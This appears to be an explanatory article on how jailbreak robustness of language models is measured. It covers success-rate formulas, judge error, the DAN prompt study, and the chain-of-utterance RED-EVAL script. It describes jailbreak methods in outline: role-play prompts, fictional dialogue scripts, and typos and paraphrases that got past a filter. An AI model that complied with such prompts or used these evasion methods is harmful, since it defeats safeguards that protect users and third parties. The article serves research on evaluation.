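# How Well Language Model Refusals Hold Up Against Reworded and Multi-Turn Requests

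## What a refusal test consists of

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models further to act as chat assistants, and they publish usage policies that list prohibited uses and content, such as help with fraud or with building weapons. When a user asks for something on the list, the model should decline, which is called a refusal. Soon after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, users began to share jailbreak prompts, which are texts that a user adds around a request to make the model answer it instead of refusing.

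Researchers measure how well refusals hold up by giving a model forbidden requests in many wordings and counting how often it complies. They usually report a single percentage, which means little unless the reader knows how they got it.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model trained only on raw text does not reliably refuse requests. Developers train it to refuse in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model example requests paired with the answers it should give, including some refusals, and adjust the network to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they would pick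 and provides the score. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early study of jailbreak prompts that circulated online, treats RLHF as ChatGPT's built-in safeguard.

OpenAI has since changed the recipe. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company paste the written policy for a topic into a request, let the model reason over the policy and answer, and discard unsafe answers with the help of another model. They then train on the reasoning and the answer with the policy text taken out of the request, so that the model learns to consult the policy from memory. The reward in the second stage used to depend on whether the model had correctly refused. From GPT-5 onward it has been a product,

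$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ is the helpfulness of the answer and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. A plainly unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. A model trained this way often gives a general, harmless part of what the user wanted, which is neither a refusal nor compliance and is awkward for any test that expects one or the other.

The change was made because refusals had proved brittle, meaning that a model's decision could change with the wording of a request even when the aim stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model from before the change, two requests for the same electrical figures for setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise, but refused the one that was slightly more open about lighting the charge. A model that answers both wordings may be unsafe, but it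 is not brittle in this sense.

Other safeguards besides the model's own refusal can also stop an answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the layers of protection for GPT-6 Astra as trained refusals, safety classifiers that run alongside the model, and detection of abuse after the fact. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, in this case roughly "allowed" and "not allowed", and a product can use one to filter the user's message, the model's reply or both. A filter can act without showing the user a refusal. In Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a flagged biology question triggers a "fallback", a switch to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut these fallbacks by about 85%, mainly to spare users with harmless questions.

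A tester who works through a finished product measures the model together with everything built around it. For cybersecurity requests, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8, because its classifiers hand those requests to Opus 4.8. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places ahead of every conversation, can also change the result. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions on its claude.ai site improved how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead reports jailbreak tests on the model with the production safeguards switched off. Its figures describe the model's own refusals, and the product would be harder for a user to break.

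### Aim, text, target, budget, judge

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides a jailbreak test into a base request, a transformation of that request, a target system and a judge. The number of attempts allowed is worth listing separately, because the test's result depends heavily on it.

The base request is supposed to carry the harmful aim, but some base requests are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected a published set of 160 "harmful" questions and found one that asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten questions under political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly harmless. The original testers had reported that models answered between 31% and 52% of the set when asked directly. Given questions like these, many of those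 answers were probably reasonable.

A tester can present the same aim to the target model in different formats. For example, a hypothetical policy might forbid helping people get into a cinema without paying.

| Format | What the tester sends | Messages | Earlier lines of dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden question | "How can I get into a cinema without paying?" | One | None |
| Chain-of-utterance (CoU) prompt | A script in which a film student questions an usher. It breaks off where the usher is about to explain how people get in without paying, and the model has to write that line. | One | The tester wrote both characters |
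| Multi-turn conversation | A question about how cinemas check tickets, then one about when staff are busiest, then the forbidden question | Three | The tester wrote the questions, the model wrote its own replies |

A CoU prompt looks like a conversation on the page, but it is one message that imitates a dialogue. The model has said nothing before it, and whatever the usher has already conceded in the script is the tester's invention. In a real multi-turn conversation the model's own words become part of its input. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write this as

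$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

where $q_t$ is the message at turn $t$, $r_t$ the reply of model $M$, and $H_{t-1}$ all the messages and replies so far. Each message may look innocent alone, and by the time the aim comes into the open the model may already have gone along with part of it. A CoU prompt can only pretend that this has happened.

Multi-turn attacks differ in how much the tester reacts to the model's replies. A fixed attack sends prewritten messages regardless of the replies, while an adaptive attack writes each message in response to them. Several of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues compare fall in between. They plan the whole sequence in advance but reword a message when it fails. Fixed prompts are easy to rerun and are the same for every model, but they also introduce bias. OpenAI built its fixed set from prompts that attacker models had written to break earlier GPT models,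 so it expected those earlier models to do worse on it than Astra. In its adaptive test, attackers probe the model and change their approach over several turns, so it is harder for a model to pass because it has seen similar prompts before.

The target is a model together with its settings. The most important setting is usually temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At temperature zero, a model gives much the same reply every time, but at higher values it can refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. The tester's budget therefore matters. It can cover repeated tries, turns of conversation, restarts, or rewordings from which the tester keeps the best.

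### Counting successes

Suppose there are $n$ forbidden requests $q_1, \dots, q_n$. The tester sends each one inside some attack text and gets a reply $R_i$. The judge returns $J(R_i, q_i) = 1$ for a success and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i, q_i).$$

The baseline ASR is the same sum with $R_i^{0}$, the reply to the bare question, in place of $R_i$:

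$$\text{ASR}_{\text{base}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i^{0}, q_i).$$

Without it one cannot tell what the attack text added. If the tester makes $k$ attempts at each request and $R_{ij}$ is the reply to attempt $j$, then

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{1 \le j \le k} J(R_{ij}, q_i),$$

which is the share of requests that fell at least once. OpenAI reports the mirror image for its adaptive attacks: the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all $n$ attempts, so the score is one minus ASR@$n$.

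ASR@$k$ rises with the number of attempts $k$, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.10 and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. A paper could therefore truthfully report a success rate of either 10% ($k = 1$) or 65% ($k = 10$) for the same attack on the same model.

Requests are seldom all equally hard. If half of them succeed with probability 0.20 per attempt and the other half never do, the average per attempt is still 0.10, but ASR@10 is now $0.5 \times (1 - 0.8^{10})$, or about 0.45. Variation in difficulty always makes ASR@10 lower than the simple formula predicts, because further attempts add nothing once a request has succeeded. Attempts at a single request are also seldom exactly independent. At temperature zero, nine repeats add almost nothing, while an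 adaptive attacker who has read nine refusals may write a better tenth message.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, account for uneven difficulty by modelling how the success probability varies between requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. The share of requests for which no attempt has succeeded after $N$ attempts then shrinks roughly as $N^{-\alpha}$, and $\alpha$ is small when many requests have a success probability near zero. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1000 to within two percentage points on average, compared with about twelve for a naive baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another at one attempt but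 a higher rate by the fifteenth.

A baseline therefore needs the same $k$ as the attack it is compared with, but papers often give the attack many tries and the bare question only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 questions mentioned above to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta, with no attack text. They sampled 50 replies per question at a high temperature, and 83% of the questions got at least one reply that counted as a success. The best published jailbreak on that model and question set had scored 88% with a similar number of tries and a slightly different judge. The mild questions in the set must account for some of the 83%, but Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found the same effect at an ordinary temperature with 50 requests that were more plainly harmful. Llama 2 7B complied with none of them on the first attempt and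 with half of them within 100 attempts, as scored by the judge that was strictest on this model. One team member read the replies informally and put the share nearer 42%.

### Who decides that an attack worked

All of these formulas contain $J$, and to choose it the tester must first decide what counts as success. Shen and colleagues require the reply to answer the question, so one that explains what a botnet is without giving the steps for building one counts as a failure.

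The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the stock refusal phrases on a list. This rule typically errs by counting nonsense and evasion as successes, since they don't contain those phrases. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to three models. The success rate was 96.0% under the keyword rule, but 2.7% when a prompted model judged the replies using StrongREJECT, a rubric for how specific and convincing an answer is. The team read 50 of the final replies from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

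*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) puts numbers on the error. Three experts labelled 100 replies, and the keyword rule agreed with their majority on 62. It passed 53.2% of the failed attacks as successes, where GPT-4 with written grading instructions passed 4.8%. Both missed 13.2% of the real successes. The effect on a reported result is easy to work out with a formula from Chouldechova and colleagues. If $\alpha$ now stands for the true success rate, the expected ASR is

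$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. With a true rate of 10%, the keyword rule would report about 57% and the GPT-4 judge about 13%. These error rates come from one small sample and will differ elsewhere. That is a problem in itself, because a judge that errs more on one model's style of reply can make two equally safe models look different.

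A trained classifier is a model that developers have fitted to replies that people have labelled. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, on 596 labelled replies. It caught 97% of the harmful ones, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Classifiers typically err by flagging too much, but not always. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, a different classifier found no successes for an attack built on nested fiction, while their prompted model found a 37% success rate. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) dropped keyword rules because they often misjudged replies in pilot runs, and used the HarmBench classifier instead, which matched human labels 82% of the time.

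A prompted model is an ordinary chat model instructed to grade replies. Gao tried three small open ones, which made the opposite error. They were usually right when they flagged a reply, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. Gao had not tuned the instructions, and GPT-4 did far better in the *Fragility* sample, so the low catch rate may be due more to small models and short instructions than to the method. Some testers choose a judge partly by the kind of error it tends to make. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the makers of the benchmark JailbreakBench picked Llama-3-70B partly for its low rate of false alarms, and accepted that this might lower every attack's score.

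All other labels are judged against human labels, but people make mistakes too. Two annotators in Gao's study read 80 replies, all containing harmful content, and disagreed about whether five of them were harmful. In two of those five, a polite refusal at the start had misled the annotator who saw no harm.

A judge's small error rate also matters more as the number of attempts per request grows. If a judge wrongly marks 4.8% of failed attempts as successes, and its mistakes are independent, it will report at least one success in ten failed attempts at the same request 39% of the time.

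## Forbidden questions combined with jailbreak prompts found online

One way to build a large refusal test is to take a list of forbidden questions and a list of jailbreak prompts and send the model every combination. Several teams did this in 2023. They could collect the jailbreak prompts online and only had to come up with the questions.

For *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues wrote 40 questions, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited. They combined these with 78 jailbreak prompts from a website called JailbreakChat and sent each combination five times each to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for a total of 31,200 queries. They judged the replies by hand. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), the site's users uploaded candidate prompts, and other users voted them up if they worked and down if they didn't, so the prompts were not a random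 sample of what people try.

Much the same team then tested more chatbots in *MASTERKEY* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They listed ten kinds of prohibited use from four providers' policies and wrote five questions for each to see which prohibitions the chatbots enforced. For the main test they kept only the four kinds that every provider restricted: illegal use, harmful content, privacy violations and adult content. Combining these 20 questions with 85 known jailbreak prompts, over ten rounds on four chatbots, comes to 68,000 queries. The prompts succeeded 21.1% of the time on GPT-3.5, 7.1% on GPT-4, and less than 1% on Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat.

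The published counts match those percentages only if each chatbot got 1,700 attempts per category, but the stated design gives 4,250. With 4,250 attempts, the rate for GPT-3.5 would be about 8%. GPT-3.5 is the easiest target with either number.

### How Shen and colleagues built the larger set

Shen and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) worked on a larger scale, gathering 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets, all posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreak prompts, relying mostly on users' tags. As a check, three people labelled 400 of the prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly. The posters were mostly amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that had shared a jailbreak prompt, 79% had done so only once.

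Many of the 1,405 jailbreak prompts are edited copies of each other. The team measured how many single-character changes it would take to turn each prompt into every other, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the prompts into 131 groups, which they call communities. Eleven of these had at least nine members. From each of the 11, the team took the earliest prompt, the latest, the most central and two at random, which gave 55 prompts to test.

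The oldest large community consists of variants of DAN, short for "do anything now", which tell the model to play a character not bound by its developer's rules. Prompts in other communities request a normal answer and an uncensored one side by side, move the conversation into a fictional world, declare it exempt from the usual rules, or demand profanity in every sentence. Jailbreak prompts average 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), about one and a half times the length of the ordinary prompts that people share. Longer jailbreak prompts did not clearly work better, as the correlation between length and success was 0.16 and not statistically significant.

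For the questions, the team gave GPT-4 one prohibited scenario at a time from OpenAI's usage policy and asked for 30 questions that it could not answer because of the policy. They did this for 13 scenarios, leaving out child sexual abuse, and checked by hand that the questions were relevant. The full set is then

$$\underbrace{13}_{\text{scenarios}} \times \underbrace{30}_{\text{questions}} \times \underbrace{5}_{\text{repeats}} \times \underbrace{11}_{\text{communities}} \times \underbrace{5}_{\text{prompts}} = 107{,}250.$$

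Each of the six models was tested on the full set. The set is less varied than its size suggests, because it combines 390 questions with 55 jailbreak prompts. But each prompt got 1,950 replies from each model, so chance has little effect on the scores of individual prompts.

There were too many replies to read by hand, so the researchers used ChatGLM, a small open model that was also one of the six being tested, to classify whether each reply answered the question. They checked its classifications against 400 labels of their own. Without examples, ChatGLM matched only 60.5% of the labels and classified almost every reply as an answer. With 15 worked examples in its instructions, it matched 89.8%.

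The published precision and recall imply that ChatGLM, the judge, wrongly counted about 14% of failed jailbreaks as successes. These errors cannot be spread evenly, because GPT-3.5 scored only 0.007 on bare questions about fraud, or about one reply in 150, which would be impossible if ChatGLM passed 14% of plain refusals. It probably recognised those easily and made more mistakes on the stranger replies that jailbreak prompts produce. Correcting the overall GPT-3.5 average for these error rates, with the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, moves it only from 0.685 to about 0.69, so the judge's errors are not the main problem with the averages. But ChatGLM did not assess the quality of the answers, which StrongREJECT later set out to score.

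### What the six models answered

| Model | Bare question (baseline ASR) | Average over 55 jailbreak prompts | Best jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 0.442 | 0.685 | 0.999 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.910 |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 0.597 | 0.681 | 0.973 |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 0.477 | 0.656 | 0.950 |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.939 |

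The last column gives the success rate of an attacker who tries all 55 prompts on a model and keeps the best one. This reasonably represents someone who picks the top entry from a site where users vote, but it overstates the effect of the typical jailbreak prompt, which raised the rate on PaLM 2 by less than three percentage points. Dolly had no reinforcement learning from human feedback and answered nearly everything even without jailbreak prompts, so they could raise its rate only slightly.

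Prompts from outside the 11 large communities did nearly as well. Shen and colleagues tried 129 of them on GPT-3.5, where the prompts averaged 0.644 and 16 scored above 0.95. A developer who blocked only the popular prompts would have missed many that worked.

### Should a model refuse everything in the policy?

In the baseline test, without jailbreak prompts, GPT-4 answered 44% of the questions, even though it had generated them as questions it could not answer. It answered 97% of those about political lobbying.

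Most of this comes from seven of the 13 scenarios: economic harm, pornography, political lobbying, legal opinion, financial advice, health consultation and government decisions. The other six are illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and privacy. The effect of the jailbreak prompts looks rather different when the published scenario figures are averaged separately for each group.

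| Model | Illegal activity, hate, malware, physical harm, fraud, privacy: bare → with jailbreak prompt | Other seven scenarios: bare → with jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.09 → 0.60 | 0.69 → 0.76 |
| GPT-4 | 0.13 → 0.55 | 0.71 → 0.80 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.28 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.62 |
| ChatGLM | 0.37 → 0.56 | 0.79 → 0.79 |
| Vicuna | 0.27 → 0.58 | 0.65 → 0.72 |
| Dolly | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.86 → 0.88 |

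GPT-3.5 nearly always refused questions about malware or fraud, and a typical jailbreak prompt overcame that refusal more than half the time. On the other seven scenarios, there were few refusals to overcome, and the jailbreak prompts made PaLM 2 less likely to answer. Shen and colleagues read replies and found that such drops occur partly because some jailbreak prompts interfere with answering. GPT-3.5 readily wrote a series of campaign emails when asked directly, but when a jailbreak prompt had cast it in an erotic role, it declined because emails were not part of the role. The judge counts that reply as a failed attack, although the reason for declining was unrelated to safety.

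It is hard to see why a model should refuse many of these questions. The published example for legal opinion is about arranging a will to reduce inheritance tax, the one for financial advice is about dividing savings between retirement and taxable accounts, and the one for health is about treatments for a liver problem. OpenAI's clause on legal advice prohibited tailored advice "without a qualified person reviewing the information", which is a rule for the person or business using the model. The model has no way to check whether a lawyer will read its reply, and answering the question about the will does not by itself break the rule.

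The clause on government decisions has the same problem. It covers the use of models in policing, criminal justice and asylum, so a single chat question can hardly violate it. GPT-4 still had to write 30 questions for it, and the published example is about how to make a fake passport. A model should refuse that question because answering it would help with a crime, so it would fit better under illegal activity. A score for this scenario is therefore a poor measure of how models handle the use that the clause was written to prevent.

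Testers still have reasons to work from the policy. It is public, they don't have to rely on their own sense of what is harmful, and a developer can hardly complain about being held to its own rules. Testing against the policy can also reveal rules that the chatbots don't follow. Deng and colleagues found that OpenAI prohibited political campaigning but its chatbots helped with it anyway. This shows a gap between the policy and the product, but it is not evidence that anyone got past a refusal. Liu and colleagues concluded from their own results that OpenAI should bring the strictness of its rules into line with law and ethical standards.

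Even this gap is hard to measure with small question sets. Deng and colleagues asked five questions per clause and classed OpenAI's ban on unauthorised legal, medical and financial advice as enforced. Shen and colleagues asked 30 questions for each kind of advice, and GPT-3.5 answered between 60% and 80% of them. The two teams may have counted cautious, general answers differently, or they may have asked different questions.

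Averaging the two groups of scenarios together makes GPT-3.5 appear to answer 41% of harmful questions with no attack, when it answered about 9% in the more plainly harmful scenarios. It also makes the jailbreak prompts look weaker, with an average gain of 0.28 instead of 0.51. Comparisons of models on the overall average therefore partly reflect how willing the models are to discuss wills and savings.

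A newer test with a different set of requests found the same split. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent eight open models 264 requests from 11 hazard categories, both on their own and inside known types of attack. They left out their safety standard's specialised advice category, where the verdict depends on disclaimers. Under attack, the overall share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. It rose from 1.6% to 16.7% for violent crimes and from 3.7% to 17.9% for indiscriminate weapons, but only from 17.7% to 20.6% for privacy, and it fell from 20.3% to 17.7% for sexual content. Maple and colleagues reason that attacks have the most refusals to overcome in the categories where models refuse most.

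Their absolute rates are uncertain because their judge flagged 37.9% of acceptable replies as unsafe in a calibration sample. That is twice the rate of unsafe replies reported for the whole attack test, so the judge must err much less on some kinds of reply than on others. Judge error is less likely to explain the difference between hazards, though the judge may also err more on some hazards than on others.

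### The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5

Shen and colleagues repeated their test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. Between the March and June 2023 versions, the average success rate of the jailbreak prompts barely changed, from 0.685 to 0.671, and the best prompt's rate went from 0.998 to 0.997. On the November version, the average was 0.103, the best prompt's rate was 0.477, and 39 of the 55 prompts worked less than one time in ten.

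The apparent large improvement in refusals did not extend to questions asked without a jailbreak prompt, for which the baseline was 0.410 in March and 0.416 in November. In November, a forbidden question was on average four times as likely to get an answer without the jailbreak prompt as with it.

The team then placed harmless questions, such as what one plus one is, inside the jailbreak prompts that had stopped working. The November version refused those too. The team concluded that OpenAI had probably added a safeguard without announcing it. Any such safeguard must have reacted to the jailbreak prompts, since the questions themselves were harmless.

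Bard and Bing Chat seem to have worked differently. Deng and colleagues timed their replies to messages that combined a harmless request with a forbidden one. Replies took about as long as usual when the harmless request came first, but Bard stopped after little more than a second when the forbidden one did. A normal Bard reply took three to eleven seconds. This suggests that both services checked the text as the model generated it and did not screen the user's message. Such a check would have let the arithmetic through.

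### Rewording the jailbreak prompt

If the November safeguard recognised known jailbreak prompts, small changes to those prompts should get past it. Shen and colleagues tested this by altering the prompts in several ways.

| Change to the jailbreak prompt | Average ASR | Best-prompt ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.103 | 0.477 |
| Machine translation into Chinese and back | 0.344 | 0.600 |
| Rewriting by an older GPT-3.5, first instruction | 0.376 | 0.687 |
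| Rewriting by an older GPT-3.5, second instruction | 0.359 | 0.714 |
| Random typos, 1% of words | 0.269 | 0.517 |
| Random typos, 5% of words | 0.388 | 0.778 |
| Random typos, 10% of words | 0.279 | 0.857 |

The typo result is the most telling because a typo does not make a request sound more innocent or provide a better reason to comply. Misspelling one word in twenty nearly quadrupled the average success rate against the November version. It should have made little difference if that version's refusals had depended on what the user wanted.

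The result is therefore much stronger evidence that a filter for known texts was brittle than that the model's judgement about harm was. The filter may have been a separate classifier that OpenAI put in front of the model, or OpenAI may have trained the model itself to refuse anything that resembled a famous jailbreak prompt. Either would refuse the arithmetic, leave the bare questions alone and fail on misspelled copies, so the experiment does not show which one OpenAI used. The experiment also did not directly test rewording the forbidden request itself, for instance into another tense, because the team altered only the text around it.

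The gains are also smaller than the rise from 0.477 to 0.857 suggests, because 0.857 is for the best prompt under the most successful kind of change. The average never rose above 0.388, slightly below the 0.416 for a bare question. Across all 13 scenarios, then, even a reworded jailbreak prompt did not help the attacker on average. It may well have helped a lot with malware or fraud, where the baseline was close to zero in March, but the averages don't show this.

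It took seven to ten paraphrases on average to find one that outperformed the original prompt, and two to three for the best prompt, so some of the gain may come from having several attempts. The extra attempts are a small obstacle for an actual user, since adding typos takes almost no effort.

Shen and colleagues also tested three ready-made filters on the March version, and none cut the average success rate by more than 0.09. The best was OpenAI's moderation service, which sorts replies into categories such as hate, violence and harassment. It cut the success rate of the most effective jailbreak prompt by 0.43. With that prompt, it unexpectedly caught 83% of the answers to health questions and about 70% of the answers to legal questions, but only 19% of those on malware and 19% of those on fraud.

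The service flagged none of the answers when the team asked the same health and legal questions without the jailbreak prompt, so it was probably reacting to the tone that the prompt had forced on the model. In the community of prompts that demand profanity, more than 22% of replies counted as toxic on a separate scale, compared with 0.01% in the DAN community. Such a filter is more likely to flag a rude answer about joint pain than a polite one about malware.

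### What became of the set

Later testers have reused the jailbreak prompts more often than the 390 questions, so their results for 2025 and 2026 models are not directly comparable with the 2023 figures. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a test of filters for multimodal models, still includes DAN prompts from online platforms among its 22 attack types.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, has the fullest set of newer figures. Its "DoAnythingNow" test consists of 300 combinations of DAN-style prompts with harmful requests adapted from HarmBench, which avoids the questions about wills and savings. A classifier decides whether each reply is a refusal, so even a muddled or useless answer counts against the model. This makes the test stricter than the 2023 one.

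| Model | Share of DoAnythingNow prompts refused |
|---|---|
| OpenThinker3 7B | 1.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 23.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 43.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B, with reasoning | 59.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 85.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B, without reasoning | 87.7% |
| K2-V2 70B Instruct | 100.0% |

Two years after these prompts became famous, some open models still refused almost none of them. Model size explains little of the difference in refusal rates. Qwen 3 32B refused less often when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, but in the related Qwen 3 VL series, the reasoning version of the 8B model refused more often than the ordinary one (83.0% versus 53.8%). Further training can quickly change a model's refusal rate. Olmo 3 32B Think refused 20.2% of the prompts in version 3.0 and 54.7% in version 3.1.

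K2-V2's perfect score needs a second look for the same reason as GPT-3.5's in November 2023. *Olmo 3* also tests models on harmless requests written in the style of jailbreak prompts. K2-V2 answered 5.7% of them, while every other model answered at least 84%. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe questions with harmless ones that contain alarming words, K2-V2 scored 87.9%, about as well as many of the others, so it was not refusing everything and seems to have learned to refuse the jailbreak style itself.

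It is debatable whether that is a fault. Few people with an honest question put it in a DAN prompt, so refusing the style rarely affects ordinary users. Maple and colleagues expect more developers to train models to do this, and think it could raise resistance while making the models only slightly less useful. Three of the larger models in their test (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to bare requests. Such training may be the reason, but the models may also have failed to understand some of the transformed requests, or the judge may have missed harm in disguised replies. The 2023 typo experiment is the main argument against relying on such training, which protects a model only to the extent that it recognises the style.

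*JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 other published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success tended to fall with each newer release. Small models sometimes looked safer than large ones because they could not follow the more complicated instructions.

Fixed templates now do badly against the best-protected commercial models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found them the weakest of four families of attack. They succeeded less often than the next weakest, one-shot persuasion, which worked in 3.0% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5. The templates it tested may not be the ones people were sharing in 2023. Role-play and template prompts were still the most successful family on the eight open models that Maple and colleagues tested, where 35.7% of them got unsafe replies.

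## Chain-of-utterance prompts: RED-EVAL and HarmfulQA

Most of the role-play prompts that people shared in 2023 tell the model what character to play and then ask it a forbidden question. A chain-of-utterance (CoU) prompt also includes a dialogue in which the character has already answered one such question. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment* (Bhardwaj and Poria, 2023) introduces a test called RED-EVAL, which uses a single CoU script and changes only the forbidden question.

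The script has two AI characters, one that asks harmful questions and one that answers helpfully without regard to safety. It opens with instructions on how the helpful character should reply and a worked example, in which that character thinks privately about how to give a full answer and then gives one. The questioner then asks the forbidden question, and the model has to write the helpful character's reply, starting with the private thoughts. The forbidden question is therefore only one line in a text that has already set the style and attitude of the reply.

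### The 200 DangerousQA questions

The questions predate the script. In *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had OpenAI's text-davinci-002 write questions to fit six adjectives: racist, stereotypical, sexist, illegal, toxic and harmful. They started with three examples, fed the model's own questions back as new examples to get more variety, and removed near-repeats by hand until they had 200 questions, which they called HarmfulQ. Bhardwaj and Poria renamed this set DangerousQA and then, confusingly, named a larger set of their own HarmfulQA.

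Shaikh and colleagues tested how models' replies to questions about harmful behaviour change when a user adds a request to think step by step, which was known to improve answers to arithmetic problems. They labelled the replies by hand as encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. The newest model they tried, text-davinci-003, discouraged it in 78% of replies to the plain question but in only 25% with the step-by-step request added. Two older models discouraged it in only 19% of replies to the plain question, so their rates had little room to fall.

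Bhardwaj and Poria reused both conditions and added their script as a third. The last column below is for a variant of the script that has a longer sample answer and a request for a longer reply.

| Model | Direct question | Step-by-step | CoU script | CoU variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0.651 | 0.367 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0.005 | 0.728 | 0.736 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.025 | 0.532 | 0.875 | 0.915 |
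| Vicuna-13B | 0.027 | 0.490 | 0.835 | 0.870 |
| StableBeluga-7B (Stability AI) | 0.102 | 0.755 | 0.915 | 0.905 |
| StableBeluga-13B (Stability AI) | 0.026 | 0.630 | 0.915 | 0.815 |
| A fine-tuned Llama 2 7B | 0.722 | 0.860 | 0.896 | 0.900 |

By August 2023, the step-by-step request no longer worked on OpenAI's chat models, though it still worked on small open models. The CoU script worked on all of them. GPT-4 gave no harmful answers to the step-by-step request, but nearly two-thirds of its replies to the CoU script were harmful.

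The zero is also far below the 44% of policy-based questions that GPT-4 answered when Shen and colleagues asked them directly. The questions and the judging method each explain part of the difference. DangerousQA has no scenarios about wills or savings. Bhardwaj and Poria also had GPT-4 decide whether each reply was harmful, whereas Shen and colleagues counted any reply that answered the question.

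The judge seems accurate enough to measure differences this large. On 400 randomly chosen question-answer pairs, its labels matched those of three human experts more than 98% of the time. But agreement could be lower on the script's odder replies if many of those pairs were plain refusals. GPT-4 was also grading its own answers, and a reply could count as harmful without being detailed enough to use.

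Chance matters more in comparisons between models. With about 200 questions, each mid-range score has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points. Bhardwaj and Poria's step-by-step results support their conclusion that larger models are harder to break, but under the CoU script Vicuna-13B beat Vicuna-7B by only eight questions, and the two StableBeluga models tied.

### The questions that the filter blocked

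GPT-4's 0.651 is not a share of all 200 questions. A content filter stopped some of the exchanges, and Bhardwaj and Poria define two success rates to deal with this:

$$\text{ASR}_1 = \frac{n_r}{n_p}, \qquad \text{ASR}_2 = \frac{n_r}{n_p - n_a},$$

where $n_r$ is the number of harmful answers, $n_p$ the number of questions sent and $n_a$ the number blocked. They use $\text{ASR}_2$ for GPT-4 and ChatGPT and $\text{ASR}_1$ for the open models, and call both "ASR" in their main results.

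The paper does report both rates in one place, its test of the script with and without the private thoughts. GPT-4's $\text{ASR}_1$ there was 0.540, or 108 of 200 questions. Its other rate was 0.651, and $108 / 0.651 \approx 166$, so the filter must have blocked about 34 questions. The same calculation gives the counts for the other rows.

| Model and script | Harmful answers | Other replies | Blocked | ASR₁ | ASR₂ |
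|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with private thoughts | 108 | 58 | 34 | 0.540 | 0.651 |
| GPT-4, without | 64 | 102 | 34 | 0.320 | 0.386 |
| ChatGPT, with private thoughts | 123 | 46 | 31 | 0.615 | 0.728 |
| ChatGPT, without | 110 | 57 | 33 | 0.550 | 0.659 |

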